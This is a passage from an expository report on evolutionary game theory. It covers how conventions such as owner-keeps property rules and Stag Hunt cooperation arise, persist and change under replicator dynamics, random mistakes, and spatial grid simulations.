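Now suppose the drivers can see who arrived first, but arriving first brings no advantage in itself. Biologists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that any real difference probably has some effect on the prize or the fight, but they studied the pure case to find out whether a difference could settle contests without one.

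Drivers can now have one habit for arriving first and another for arriving second. Let a be the share of first arrivals who yield and b the share of second arrivals who yield. Someone who arrives first faces an opponent who yields with probability b, and does better by yielding only if b is below 1/3. For someone who arrives second, what matters is whether a is below 1/3. If people adjust the two habits separately, the equations become

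da/dt = a(1 − a)(1 − 3b)

db/dt = b(1 − b)(1 − 3a).

The population can still stay at a = b = 1/3, but any small difference between the roles now grows. Suppose that by chance 30% of first arrivals yield and 40% of second arrivals do. First arrivals earn 1.0 by holding out and 0.8 by yielding, so fewer of them yield. Second arrivals earn 0.6 by yielding and 0.5 by holding out, so more of them yield. Each change strengthens the other, until first arrivals never yield and second arrivals always do. If the percentages had been reversed, the population would have ended with the opposite rule.

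Close to the mixed state, a gap between a and b grows at a rate of 2/3, while an equal change in both shrinks at the same rate. One third yielding was stable when drivers could not distinguish the roles, because they had to behave the same way in both and no gap could open.

### Two rules that pass the same test

The first player to arrive is the owner, and the second is the newcomer. A player following the owner-keeps rule, which biologists call Bourgeois, holds out as owner and yields as newcomer. This is the first-to-arrive rule from the previous section. Two players who both follow it get an average payoff of 2 each if each is the owner half the time.

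In a population where owners hold out and newcomers yield, drivers get 4 as owner and 0 as newcomer, an average of 2. A rare driver who always holds out gets 4 as owner and −1 as newcomer, an average of 1.5, and one who always yields gets 2 and 0, an average of 1. Neither can spread, because both average less than the rest of the population.

The newcomer-takes rule, or anti-Bourgeois, reverses the roles but gives the same averages. Its followers earn 0 as owners and 4 as newcomers, for an average of 2. Among them, a driver who always holds out gets −1 as owner and 4 as newcomer, averaging 1.5, and one who always yields gets 0 as owner and 2 as newcomer, averaging 1.

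| Strategy | Against owner-keeps | Against newcomer-takes | Against random yielders (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-keeps | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Newcomer-takes | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Always hold out | 3/2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Always yield | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Yield at random (1/3) | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The table also shows how either rule can displace random yielding. Suppose a few people follow owner-keeps. Against random yielders they earn 2/3, the same as everyone else, but against another follower of owner-keeps they earn 2, while a random yielder earns only 4/3. Random yielding therefore fails the tie-break that it passed when nobody could see the roles.

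Which of the two rules evolves depends on history. Biologists had already found this kind of result in contests without roles. Maynard Smith and Price had concluded that animals would display peacefully and fight only if attacked. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves (1975) found a second stable outcome with the same weapons and prizes, a mixture of animals that fight and bullies that attack but run away if the opponent fights back. Which outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

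### Sugden's account of property

In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden applied evolutionary game theory to human conventions, including those of property, and argued that they can arise among self-interested people. His 1989 article opens with a Yorkshire village where whoever reached the shore first after a storm could claim the driftwood. Sugden wanted to explain how such rules develop without a designer and last without formal enforcement.

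When applied to people, the replicator equation describes imitation and learning instead of breeding. People don't need to understand the game, but they must be able to tell which habits work better. Drivers who cross the same bridge every day can plausibly do this, since they can learn from their own near misses. It is less plausible in rare disputes, such as those over inheritance, where people have little experience and may never find out how others fared.

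Within those limits, the model shows how spontaneous order can arise. Elaine Sternberg (2025), in an essay also titled *Spontaneous Order*, considers such order crucial to defending individual liberty. The two-role model gives her argument only limited support, because the same process could produce a rule under which nobody keeps anything for long.

But newcomer-takes rules are very rare in nature, and most human societies give some weight to being there first. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* traces the difficulty of explaining this to the game's symmetry. Owner and newcomer are only labels, and swapping them leaves every payoff unchanged, so the model cannot favour one over the other unless something else distinguishes them. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) adds that in theory any other visible difference could settle who yields as well as possession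 does, and then tests the matter in the laboratory.

### Salience and the head start

Sugden thinks the rules that become established are those that can take root fastest where no convention exists. Comparing a world where everyone follows one rule with a world where everyone follows another is unhelpful, in his view, because both rules would last. People are more likely to try a rule that resembles one they already know, so conventions spread by analogy. For example, before Sugden had seen how drivers behaved at a narrow bridge on his way to work, he expected whoever was closer to the bridge to have the right of way, by analogy with "first come, first served", and he was right.

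The replicator equations suggest that a head start matters so much because a rule spreads slowly while few people follow it. If 5% of drivers follow owner-keeps and the rest yield at random, the rule-followers average a payoff of 0.73 and the others 0.70, a difference that few people would notice. Once half the drivers follow the rule, the averages are 1.33 and 1.00. The advantage of following the rule is always two thirds of the share of drivers who already follow it, so a rule that many people try from the outset avoids the slow early stages.

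The analogy explains the rule at the bridge by pointing to a rule about queues, but it does not explain where "first come, first served" came from. It also predicts that unusual rules should be common where people have unusual experience to draw on. Salience therefore explains how an existing preference for first arrivals spreads better than it explains why so many species and societies have one.

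### Holders who care more or fight better

Owners may have more at stake. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish a "common-sense" rule, under which the contestant with more to gain or the better chance in a fight wins, from a "paradoxical" rule, under which that contestant gives way. Both rules can be stable in their model of waiting contests, which whoever persists longer wins. But a population that has ignored the difference can evolve only towards the common-sense rule.

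The same thing happens in Chicken. Suppose the owner values the prize at 5 and the newcomer values it at 3, an injury still reduces the payoff by 6, and one third of people in each role yield. Owners then average 4/3 by holding out and 5/6 by yielding, while newcomers average 0 by holding out and 1/2 by yielding. Owners therefore start to hold out more often and newcomers to yield more often, which moves the population towards owner-keeps.

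A population that already followed newcomer-takes would keep doing so. An owner who resisted would get (5 − 6)/2 = −1/2, instead of 0 for giving way. Resisting would be better only if the owner valued the prize at more than 6, the loss from an injury. An owner who fights better than the newcomer would also need a large advantage. If both value the prize at 4 and the owner wins a fraction w of fights, resisting an aggressive newcomer gives the owner an average of 4w − 6(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above 0.6. If an injury meant a loss of 36, the owner would have to win more than 90% of fights, so dangerous fights help to preserve a strange convention as well as a sensible one.

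Several economists have tried to explain why holders should care more. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. In *The evolution of private property*, Gintis (2007) models this effect as respect for private property where no court or other third party enforces contracts. He draws on the Hawk-Dove game with an owner-keeps strategy and on Maynard Smith's waiting contests, and he treats animals' respect for territory as a natural form of property. In a later chapter, *The Endowment Effect and the Origin of Private Property*, Gintis (2008) argues that the effect probably has a genetic basis, because no plausible cultural norm encourages it and because most human evolution took place before institutions existed to protect property.

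Eswaran and Neary, in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Emergence of Property Rights*, reach a related conclusion from a model in which preferences evolve. In the model, people come to value an object more if they hold it or made it, and they put more effort into keeping it than an outsider puts into taking it. Unlike the simple owner-keeps rule, the model covers the maker of an object as well as its holder.

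These accounts explain more than salience does, since an inherited attachment would favour owners in every society. They also imply that the difference between owner and newcomer is less arbitrary. If holders value things more, the two possible conventions are not equally good, and first possession is partly a sign of who will fight.

### Mistakes about who the owner is

An owner who leaves for a while may return to find someone else who also claims to be the owner. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* finds that this kind of confusion over ownership helps the convention that the owner keeps the resource.

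This can happen in the bridge example if we change it slightly, so that a newcomer wrongly believes with probability e that they arrived first, while the true owner always knows who did. Under owner-keeps, mistaken newcomers hold out and sometimes crash. As long as e is below 1/2, holding out is still the best choice for people who think they are owners, because most of them are right and will meet a newcomer who yields.

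Under newcomer-takes, people who think they are owners yield. But some of them are newcomers facing an owner who is about to give way, so they would get 4 by holding out and only 2 by yielding. True owners also have a better chance of winning if they resist, because some newcomers mistakenly yield. Once e exceeds 1/5, these two gains together make it worth abandoning the rule. If a quarter of newcomers were confused, only owner-keeps would survive.

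One mistake in five is a high error rate, and both rules remain stable in this example when errors are rarer. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* likewise concludes that confusion does not fully explain why the newcomer-takes rule is extremely rare in nature.

### Endless swaps

A more familiar objection to the newcomer-takes rule is that nobody would settle down. Each owner would give way to the next arrival, then become a newcomer and displace somebody else. Maynard Smith called this an infinite regress, and *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee 2018) argues that the losses from constant moving explain why the rule is rare.

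Moving costs make newcomer-takes a worse rule to live under, but they need not make it unstable. Suppose an owner who loses a place incurs a cost k to find another. Giving way to a newcomer then always costs k. Fighting costs 1 on average, as before, plus k in the half of fights that the owner loses, for an average of 1 + k/2. Giving way is the better choice while k is below 2, half the value of the place. Below that level, everyone would be better off under owner-keeps, but no owner would gain by being the first to resist.

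The mathematician Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and the biologist Tom Sherratt worked out a fuller version in 2014, in which the same two animals meet again with a fixed probability. When that probability and the fitness lost by fighting are both high enough, owner-keeps is the only stable convention. The thresholds depend on how much fitness an animal loses by taking up and giving up ownership. Outside that range, newcomer-takes can survive despite the waste. So the infinite regress argument against newcomer-takes holds for some populations, particularly small ones in which neighbours meet often, but not for all.

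Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, objected to treating the value of a territory and the cost of a fight as fixed numbers. Frequent fighting makes a territory less valuable, because its owner faces more challenges, and it also kills competitors. In their model, animals without a territory can challenge an owner or wait for one to die. Suppose owners and homeless animals both have a death rate of 0.5, and each homeless animal visits one territory per unit of time. If nobody fights, there is one homeless animal for each territory, and it finds a vacancy at a rate of 0.5. If everyone fights and half of all fights kill the loser, there are half as many homeless animals and more owners die, so the rate rises to 1.25 and waiting becomes a better option.

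Kokko and colleagues found that newcomer-takes was stable under all the conditions where full respect for owners was stable, and under some others. But when a population started with everyone fighting, the most likely result was that owners always defended their territories and others challenged them only sometimes or never. Under some conditions the fighting continued, especially where animals without a territory died young and seldom found a vacant one, so they had little to lose by attacking.

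This is a stronger explanation than moving costs alone because it works even when owners have no advantage in a fight. But it depends on the population starting out in constant fighting, which is a reasonable guess for territorial animals and much less certain for people dividing up a new resource, because they bring rules from elsewhere.

### From possession to trade

The first of the two parts of Yee's model concerns possession, and allows for people being owners less than half the time. If a third of the population has land and everyone tries to enter every plot they do not own, Yee calculates that an average person is the owner in a quarter of their encounters. If the prize is 4 and a fight subtracts 3 from each side's payoff, following the owner-keeps rule earns 1, always fighting earns 1/4 and always yielding earns 1/2. Owner-keeps stays stable however rare ownership is, because yielding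 to an owner who will fight is always better than fighting back.

Yee describes owner-keeps as the unique stable strategy, but it is unique only because his model excludes newcomer-takes. He acknowledges that newcomer-takes would also be stable against fighters and yielders, but rejects it because of moving costs, which his equations do not include.

The average also combines unequal payoffs. People with land get 4 each time they defend it, while those without land always arrive as newcomers and get 0. *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) criticises the classic model for ignoring the relative numbers of owners and intruders, an omission that can lead to false predictions. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) finds that inequality limits a different strategy, in which animals refrain from taking what others hold but retaliate if someone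 takes from them. This strategy is stable when two animals have fairly similar holdings, but not when one has far more than the other.

In the second part of the model, Yee adds people who follow owner-keeps but will trade with each other. Suppose that in every dispute one side values the land at 5 and the other at 3, and that each is equally likely to be the owner. Two people who follow owner-keeps without trading average 2, as before. Two traders average 2.5, because half the time the newcomer values the land more, and the owner can then sell it for, say, 4, so that both gain 1. Against traders, those who follow owner-keeps without trading still average 2, those who always fight average 1.5, and those who always yield average 1. Trade therefore spreads once traders start meeting each other.

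If a fight costs each side only 1.8 instead of 3, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both trading and fighting are stable. Traders still earn 2.5 from each other, while someone who fights them earns 2.1. But in a population of fighters, who average 0.2, a lone trader would average 0.1. Yee suggests that this might explain why some kinds of legal dispute usually settle and others usually go to trial, and that penalties could move a population from one pattern to the other by changing the cost of fighting.

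The model assumes that traders recognise each other and already have a way to agree on a price, both large parts of what a theory of markets would need to explain. Yee thinks that animals rarely trade with strangers because they lack money or another way to keep accounts.

Even the possession model explains only part of what people usually mean by property. It shows why a newcomer backs down from an owner who is present and ready to fight. But a householder on holiday still owns the house, and neighbours, police and courts may defend that claim although they have no stake in it. The two-player game leaves out these third parties, though Sugden's resentment argument gives neighbours a reason to disapprove of a thief if they expect to be the next victims.

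## Evolutionary models with random mistakes: which convention lasts

In the models described so far, a population that reaches a stable convention never leaves it, so the starting point decides the outcome. But people forget, experiment and misread one another, and enough mistakes at the same time can push a group from one convention to another. Two papers from 1993 used this idea to predict which convention a group will follow most of the time, wherever it began.

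Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread while players continue to change strategy at random. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, assumed that players see only part of what others did in the past, choose the best response to it and occasionally make a mistake. Young's players need no common knowledge and very little rationality.

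Because mistakes can move the group from any convention to any other, where the group started eventually stops mattering. Theorists then study what share of the time the group spends in each convention. As mistakes become rarer, one convention's share typically approaches 100%, and they call that convention stochastically stable.

### Counting errors in the Stag Hunt

Suppose 20 villagers hunt in pairs, and each hunts once a season with each of the other 19. As before, a shared stag is worth 4, hunting stag alone is worth 0 and a hare is always worth 3. Villagers reconsider one at a time and choose whatever would do best against the others' latest choices. Stag is the better choice only if more than 3/4 of the others hunt it, which means at least 15 of the 19.

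If everyone hunts hare and a few villagers go after the stag by mistake, they get nothing and return to hares. The remaining hare hunters have a reason to join them only if 15 villagers make the mistake together. If everyone hunts stag, five mistakes are enough to give the rest a reason to switch, because each of the 15 remaining stag hunters then sees only 14 others hunting stag. In both cases the group reaches 15 stag hunters and five hare hunters, and it can then move to all stag or all hare, depending on who reconsiders first.

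The table shows the average wait for a season with enough mistakes, if villagers err independently.

| Chance that a villager errs in a season | Five errors (to leave stag) | Fifteen errors (to leave hare) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 seasons | 100 billion seasons |
| 1% | 730,000 seasons | 7 × 10²⁵ seasons |

The village therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off hunting stag. Rarer mistakes lengthen the wait to leave either convention, but they lengthen the wait to leave hare far more.

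### The link to risk dominance

In a group of N people with a tipping point of p, it takes about pN errors to leave the hare convention and about (1 − p)N to leave the stag convention. Hare therefore lasts longer whenever p is above 1/2, which is also the condition for hare to be risk dominant.

In general, p = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. Here P − S is the 3 that a lone stag hunter loses among hare hunters, and R − T is the 1 that a lone hare hunter loses among stag hunters. If a shared stag were worth 7 instead of 4, R − T would rise to 4 and p would fall to 3/7. Leaving hare would then take 9 errors and leaving stag 11, so stag would be the stochastically stable convention. Hare remains stochastically stable as long as a shared stag is worth less than 6, twice the value of a hare.

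This count assumes that there are two choices, people do best by matching each other, everyone meets everyone, and mistakes are equally likely in both conventions. With three or more choices, a group may pass through one convention on its way to another, so comparing conventions in pairs may not be enough.

Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes a version that relaxes two of these assumptions. People may interact more with some neighbours than with others, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's payoff and β measures how reliably people choose the action with the higher payoff.

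In the Stag Hunt, each pair of neighbours scores 3 if both hunt hare, 1 if both hunt stag and 0 if they differ. The 3 and the 1 are again what a player loses by switching alone. Each pair's score is weighted by how much the two interact, and the long-run probability of any pattern of choices rises exponentially with the weighted total. This total is highest when everyone hunts hare, so that convention prevails on any network in which each pair's weight is the same in both directions.

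### Owner-keeps and newcomer-takes again

Young's approach also covers games with roles, in which people respond to a sample of what those in the other role have done. In Chicken with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1, newcomers abandon the owner-keeps rule if more than a third of the owners in their sample yielded by mistake, and owners abandon newcomer-takes if more than a third of the newcomers in their sample did the same. The two rules are equally easy to leave, so both are stochastically stable and the approach favours neither.

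The tie breaks if owners and newcomers value the prize differently. In the earlier example, the owner valued the prize at 5, the newcomer valued it at 3 and an injury cost 6. Newcomers would then abandon owner-keeps only if more than half the owners yielded by mistake, whereas owners would abandon newcomer-takes if just over a sixth of newcomers did. Without mistakes, newcomer-takes would survive unless owners valued the prize at more than 6. With mistakes, owners need a much smaller attachment to what they hold for owner-keeps to prevail in the long run. This may help explain why newcomer-takes rules are so rare, provided the long-run outcome arrives soon enough to matter.

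### How long is the long run?

The convention that the theory favors in the long run may not emerge in any realistic time. In a village of 200, leaving the stag convention takes 50 simultaneous errors. If each villager errs 1% of the time, the average wait is about 10⁵³ seasons, far longer than the age of the universe. Leaving the hare convention would take even longer, so in practice the village would keep whichever convention it started with. Young acknowledges that the theory does not directly predict how quickly a norm will form, because that depends on how noisy people's choices are.

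The economist Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that the wait can be much shorter if people interact mainly with their neighbours. Suppose the 20 villagers live around a lake and hunt only with the person on either side. Someone with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare does better with hare, because the share of neighbours hunting stag is 1/2, below the 3/4 needed to make stag the better choice. If two adjacent villagers switch to hare by mistake, each has a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither has a reason to switch back. The villagers next to them now do better with hare too, so the change spreads around the lake.

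With an error rate of 1%, two neighbours err together about once in 500 seasons. Where all the villagers hunt with one another, five err together about once in 730,000 seasons. With 200 people around the lake, the change would start sooner, because two neighbours would err together about once in 50 seasons, but the new convention would have further to spread.

Local interaction does much less to help the village move from hare to stag. A hare hunter by the lake switches only if both neighbours hunt stag, so at least ten of the 20 villagers, one at every other house, must hunt stag by mistake. Ellison's reply therefore makes the theory's prediction more relevant to real groups, but it also implies that the stag convention is more fragile.

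The efficient convention can still win if people can follow both. Goyal and Janssen (1997) modelled two communities with different conventions, whose members can give up some of their payoff to be able to follow both, much as someone might put effort into learning a second language. When interaction is local and this sacrifice is small, the convention that is better for everyone prevails in both communities. When the sacrifice is large, the risk-dominant convention prevails, and when it is intermediate, the two coexist.

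### Which mistakes are likely?

A deeper objection is that people may not be equally likely to err in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, pointed out that theorists often interpret mistakes as experiments. People already earning the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while those in a worse convention may do so in the hope of reaching a better one.

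Suppose hare hunters err with probability ε and stag hunters with the smaller probability ε^α, where α is above 1. The chance of 15 errors among hare hunters is then roughly proportional to ε¹⁵, and the chance of five errors among stag hunters to ε^(5α). The stag convention is therefore harder to leave when 5α exceeds 15, which means α must be above 3. In Bergin and Lipman's example, the tipping point is 3/5 and α only has to exceed 3/2.

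This condition is demanding for the Stag Hunt payoffs used here. If hare hunters err once in a hundred times, stag hunters must err less than once in a million. If stag hunters were only ten times less likely to err at every value of ε, the same convention would still prevail as errors became very rare, because a fixed ratio matters less and less compared with the difference between needing five errors and needing fifteen.

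Bergin and Lipman also proved that the model with mistakes can settle as close as one likes to any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, given suitable small error rates that vary from state to state. Which convention the model selects therefore depends on assumptions about how error rates differ, so they called for a theory of why people err.

One possible theory, Young's rule that people make a mistake less often when it loses them more, favours hare, because the first villager to stray from the hare convention loses 3 per hunt and the first to stray from the stag convention loses only 1. The idea that dissatisfied people experiment more favours stag. Both seem psychologically plausible, so choosing between them requires evidence about how people actually depart from a convention.

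### Local conformity, global diversity and sudden change

Young draws several predictions from these models that do not depend on which convention wins. People within a community should behave more alike than their circumstances alone would explain. Communities that rarely interact may follow different norms even if they are otherwise similar. Young calls this pattern local conformity and global diversity. In the United States, for example, the standard treatment for some medical conditions differs markedly between regions with no significant difference in cost.

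Norms should also last for a long time, with nearly everyone following them, and then change abruptly. In the village of 20, if four villagers stop hunting stag, they will soon return to it, but if a fifth stops too, the whole convention can collapse. Young cites foot binding in China, which lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation.

A norm can also outlast the conditions that produced it, as with customary crop shares in Illinois. Many Americans kept retiring at 65 until well into the 1990s, even though a legal change in the early 1960s had made expected benefits about the same at any retirement age from 62 to 65.

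Global diversity, in which communities keep different conventions, does not fit easily with the prediction that one convention prevails. At an error rate of 1%, a village that starts by hunting stag has almost a nine-in-ten chance of still doing so after 100,000 seasons, so neighbouring villages could differ for a very long time. At a rate of 10%, it would probably abandon stag within a few decades, and nearly all villages would end up hunting hare. The model therefore predicts diversity over periods shorter than the typical time a village takes to switch, and one prevailing convention over longer periods. Both predictions can hold at all time scales only when the conventions are equally hard to leave, like driving on the left and driving on the right.

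The theory also predicts who benefits from a norm. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six buyers bargained repeatedly with a computerised seller over 17 units. In each round, a buyer and the seller each named the amount they wanted, and both got nothing if the total was above 17. Buyers first saw a sample of the seller's recent demands on their neighbours in a network.

Eleven of 13 groups reached a norm, after 33 rounds on average, with buyers getting between 9 and 14 units. Buyers who each had four neighbours demanded about 10% more than buyers in a star-shaped network, where five of the six had only one neighbour. This agrees with the theory, in which a few high demands can discourage someone who sees a small sample. But Gallo programmed the seller to follow the model, with random demands 5% of the time, so the experiment tested the model only for buyers.

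### Ways out of the hare convention

In *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, Skyrms uses the same Stag Hunt payoffs to represent the choice between joining a social contract and staying out of it. The problem is then how a group can move from a bad equilibrium to a better one when the first people to try are likely to lose. Skyrms's work suggests three ways, all of which make stag hunters meet each other more often than they would by chance.

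One way is for neighbours to imitate success. Suppose the villagers around the lake copy whoever earned the most among the people living up to two houses away. If three adjacent villagers hunt stag, the middle one earns 8 from two hunts, the outer two earn 4 each and the hare hunters next to them earn 6 each. Those hare hunters see the middle villager's 8 and switch to stag. The outer stag hunters see it too, so they carry on. The group grows until the whole village hunts stag.

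Three adjacent errors are therefore enough to replace the hare convention. When the same villagers chose best responses, two adjacent errors were enough to destroy the stag convention. So neighbourhoods can favour either convention, depending on how people learn.

People can also choose their partners. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, people start by meeting at random and gradually return more often to partners they have done well with. A stag hunter does well only with other stag hunters, so stag hunters learn to visit each other. Once more than 3/4 of a stag hunter's meetings are with other stag hunters, hunting stag yields more than hunting hare, however rare stag hunters are in the population.

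The outcome in this model depends on how quickly people change partners compared with how quickly they change strategies. If partners are fixed, stag hunters can be stuck with hare hunters until they give up and hunt hare as well. If people change partners quickly, stag hunters find one another and do well, and hare hunters gradually switch to stag.

The third way is to exchange signals before the hunt, even if the signals don't directly affect payoffs and have no meaning at first. With two signals, red and green, a strategy specifies which one to send and what to hunt after seeing each, which makes eight strategies. Suppose everyone sends red and always hunts hare. A newcomer who sends green, and hunts stag only with others who send green, still gets 3 from the existing population. Two such newcomers get 4 from each other, so their strategy can spread without anyone risking hunting stag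 alone.

Nobody gains by faking the signal, since someone who sends green and then hunts hare gets 3 instead of 4. The strategy would be harder to establish if hare hunters already used both colours, because green would no longer identify stag hunters. Even so, Skyrms considered all possible starting mixtures in a large population and found that signals greatly increased the proportion that led to stag hunting. In a small population with rare innovations, four or five signals changed the group from mostly hunting hare to mostly hunting stag.

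Signals increased cooperation even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players do gain by faking them. Cooperators used a signal to recognise one another, impostors learned to copy it, and new cooperators then adopted a different one. With six signals, the group could spend most of its time cooperating. This cooperation depends on a continuing supply of new signals, whereas stag hunters who have found each other have no reason to stop cooperating.

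### Why some groups change norms more slowly

Other models start with an established norm and then introduce a better one. In *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017), two people who both follow the old norm each get a payoff of *a*, and two who both follow the new one each get *b*. If they follow different norms, each gets only a fraction 1 − *c* of the usual payoff, where *c*, between 0 and 1, represents the need for coordination.

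Let a = 1 and b = 1.15, so the new norm is 15% better. The first person to adopt it gets 1.15(1 − c) instead of 1, which is an improvement only if c is below 0.13. Above that level, the old norm is stable, and the new one spreads only if enough people adopt it together. The required share is 19% when c is 0.2, 40% when c is 0.5 and 47% when c is 1.

De and colleagues also simulated 2,500 agents on a grid and swapped the payoffs of the two norms partway through. Agents with less need for coordination changed norms sooner, and those with a very high need might not change at all. This result follows closely from the set-up, which defines the need for coordination, c, as the penalty for being different. Because the new norm is risk dominant as well as better, rare and equally likely mistakes would eventually select it, and the need for coordination determines how long that takes.

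When agents could copy each other's willingness to experiment as well as each other's norm, most came to experiment rarely if the need for coordination was high. This happened even though the better norm changed every 75 rounds, which made experimenting sometimes useful. The result gives part of the explanation Bergin and Lipman asked for of why error rates vary, but it accounts for differences between societies, not between two conventions in the same society.

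Conformity can also speed up a change once it is under way. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018) models fitness as a combination of a norm's direct benefit and a reward for being in the majority. If the new norm's direct advantage is 0.7 and conformity has a weight of 0.1, the new norm's overall advantage rises from 0.53 while it is in the minority to 0.73 once it has a majority. With a conformity weight of 0.4, it rises from 0.02 to 0.82.

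The more conformist society therefore barely changes at first and then changes faster than the other. If the weight is above 0.41, a small minority cannot start the change. The late acceleration also depends on a sharp difference between being in the minority and in the majority. When social pressure instead varies gradually with the number of followers, the less conformist society has the higher peak rate of change.

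### Rewarding people for being different

*Invasion of optimal social contracts* (Lütz, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) models how a temporary incentive can move a population from a worse social contract to a better one. People play the Stag Hunt in all their groups, but in one group they also play Snowdrift, which rewards them for doing something different from the others. If the incentive is too weak, the old contract survives, and if it is too strong, the two contracts coexist. At intermediate strengths, the better contract can start with a small minority and take over, and it remains an equilibrium after the incentive ends.

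Whether a suitable strength exists depends on the payoffs. Suppose stag hunters count as shovellers, and add w times the earlier Snowdrift payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 to the standard Stag Hunt. Stag is then the better reply to hare only if 2w > 3, or w > 1.5. It is the better reply to stag only if 4 + 3w > 3 + 4w, or w < 1. No value of w satisfies both conditions. Between 1 and 1.5, hare is the better reply to both stag and hare, but shared stag still gives each player a higher payoff than shared hare, so the incentive creates a Prisoner's Dilemma.

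If clearing the snow costs 1 instead of 2, any w between 1 and 2 works. The incentive must help the first people to try the new contract much more than it helps those who hold back once others have joined. Lütz and colleagues also find that the incentive must be stronger when people belong to more groups, because they face the old contract's social pressure in more places.

The new contract also may not be permanent if people make mistakes. In the village of 20, hare is still the risk-dominant convention after the incentive ends, and five simultaneous errors can restore it. At an error rate of 1%, this would take 730,000 seasons on average, but if people erred 10% of the time, the benefit might last only a couple of decades.

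### Deciding from a single try

Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, argue that people may cooperate because they are not fully rational. They consider "procedurally rational" players, who imagine trying each action once against an opponent drawn according to their beliefs, then choose whichever gave the better result. In the model, pairs of such players always end up cooperating unless both start out certain that the other will not. Fully rational players can get stuck in mutual defection, and they cannot invade a population of procedurally rational players.

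The result depends on a change to the payoffs. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty assume that people care so much about their reputation that they would rather be cheated than cheat. In the village, someone who hunts hare while a partner waits for the stag would then get less than the partner's 0, say −1 instead of 3. This lowers the tipping point from 3/4 to 3/8, so stag is risk dominant even when everyone is fully rational.

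Suppose 10% of villagers hunt stag. With the changed payoffs, someone who tries each action once will choose stag if they meet a stag hunter when trying stag, which has a probability of 0.1. They will also choose stag if they meet a hare hunter when trying stag and a stag hunter when trying hare, because stag then yields 0 and hare yields −1. This has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total probability of choosing stag is therefore 0.19, and repeating the process steadily increases the share of stag hunters.

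With the original payoffs, the hare trial always gives 3, so a player chooses stag only when the stag trial gives 4. The probability of choosing stag therefore equals the share who already hunt it, 0.1, and there is no tendency towards either convention. Limited reasoning removes the tendency towards hare in the ordinary Stag Hunt, but the tendency towards stag comes from the assumed dislike of letting a partner down.

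## Simulations on grids and fixed networks

The village around the lake is simple enough to work out by hand because each villager has only two neighbours. On a two-dimensional grid the patterns soon become too complicated for that, so researchers use a computer. Most simulations follow the same steps:

1. Put an agent on every square of a grid and give each a choice at random, such as shovelling or staying in the car. Opposite edges of the grid usually join up, so that no agent is at a border.
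2. Let each agent play the game with its neighbours, either the four on adjoining squares or the eight that include the diagonals. The agent makes the same choice with all of them and adds up its payoffs.
3. Let each agent compare its total with its neighbours' totals and perhaps copy one that earned more.
4. Repeat until the share making each choice settles down.

Two copying rules are common in these simulations. Under the replicator rule, an agent picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. If all agents were neighbours, this rule would give the same result as the replicator equation. Under the copy-the-best rule, an agent always copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did.

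The table shows one round of Snowdrift on a patch of the grid, where each agent has four neighbours and the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. Everyone to the left of the patch shovels, and everyone to the right stays in the car. The rows above the patch repeat its top row, and the rows below repeat its bottom row. One agent who stays in the car is in a notch in the border between the two groups.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
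|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Shovels: 12 | Shovels: 10 | Stays: 4 | Stays: 0 |
| **Middle** | Shovels: 11 | Stays (notch): 12 | Stays: 0 | Stays: 0 |
| **Bottom** | Shovels: 12 | Shovels: 10 | Stays: 4 | Stays: 0 |

The agent in the notch has three neighbours who shovel, so it gets 3 × 4 = 12. The shoveller above it has two neighbours who shovel and two who don't, so it gets 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 10.

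Suppose an agent copies a better-earning neighbour with probability equal to the difference between their totals divided by 16, the largest possible difference. In the top row, the agent with 4 looks at the shoveller on its left a quarter of the time and copies it with probability 6/16, so it has about a 9% chance of starting to shovel. The shoveller with 10 looks at the notch a quarter of the time and copies the agent there with probability 2/16, so it has about a 3% chance of stopping. Shovelling therefore tends to spread along the straight parts of the border, while staying in the car spreads from the notches. Because agents switch at random, a straight border soon becomes ragged.

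### Why a grid can reduce shovelling

The biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May made these models popular with *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992). They simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid where each player had eight neighbours and followed the copy-the-best rule. In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, cooperation would have died out. It survived on the grid because cooperators formed clusters and earned enough from each other to make up for their losses at the edges.

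In *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the Snowdrift game* (2004), Hauert and Doebeli found that a grid often reduces cooperation in Snowdrift, even though the game favours cooperators more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. They scaled the payoffs so that R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c) measures the cost of shovelling relative to its benefit. In a well-mixed population, the share who shovel is 1 − r, or 2/3 with the payoffs used in this report.

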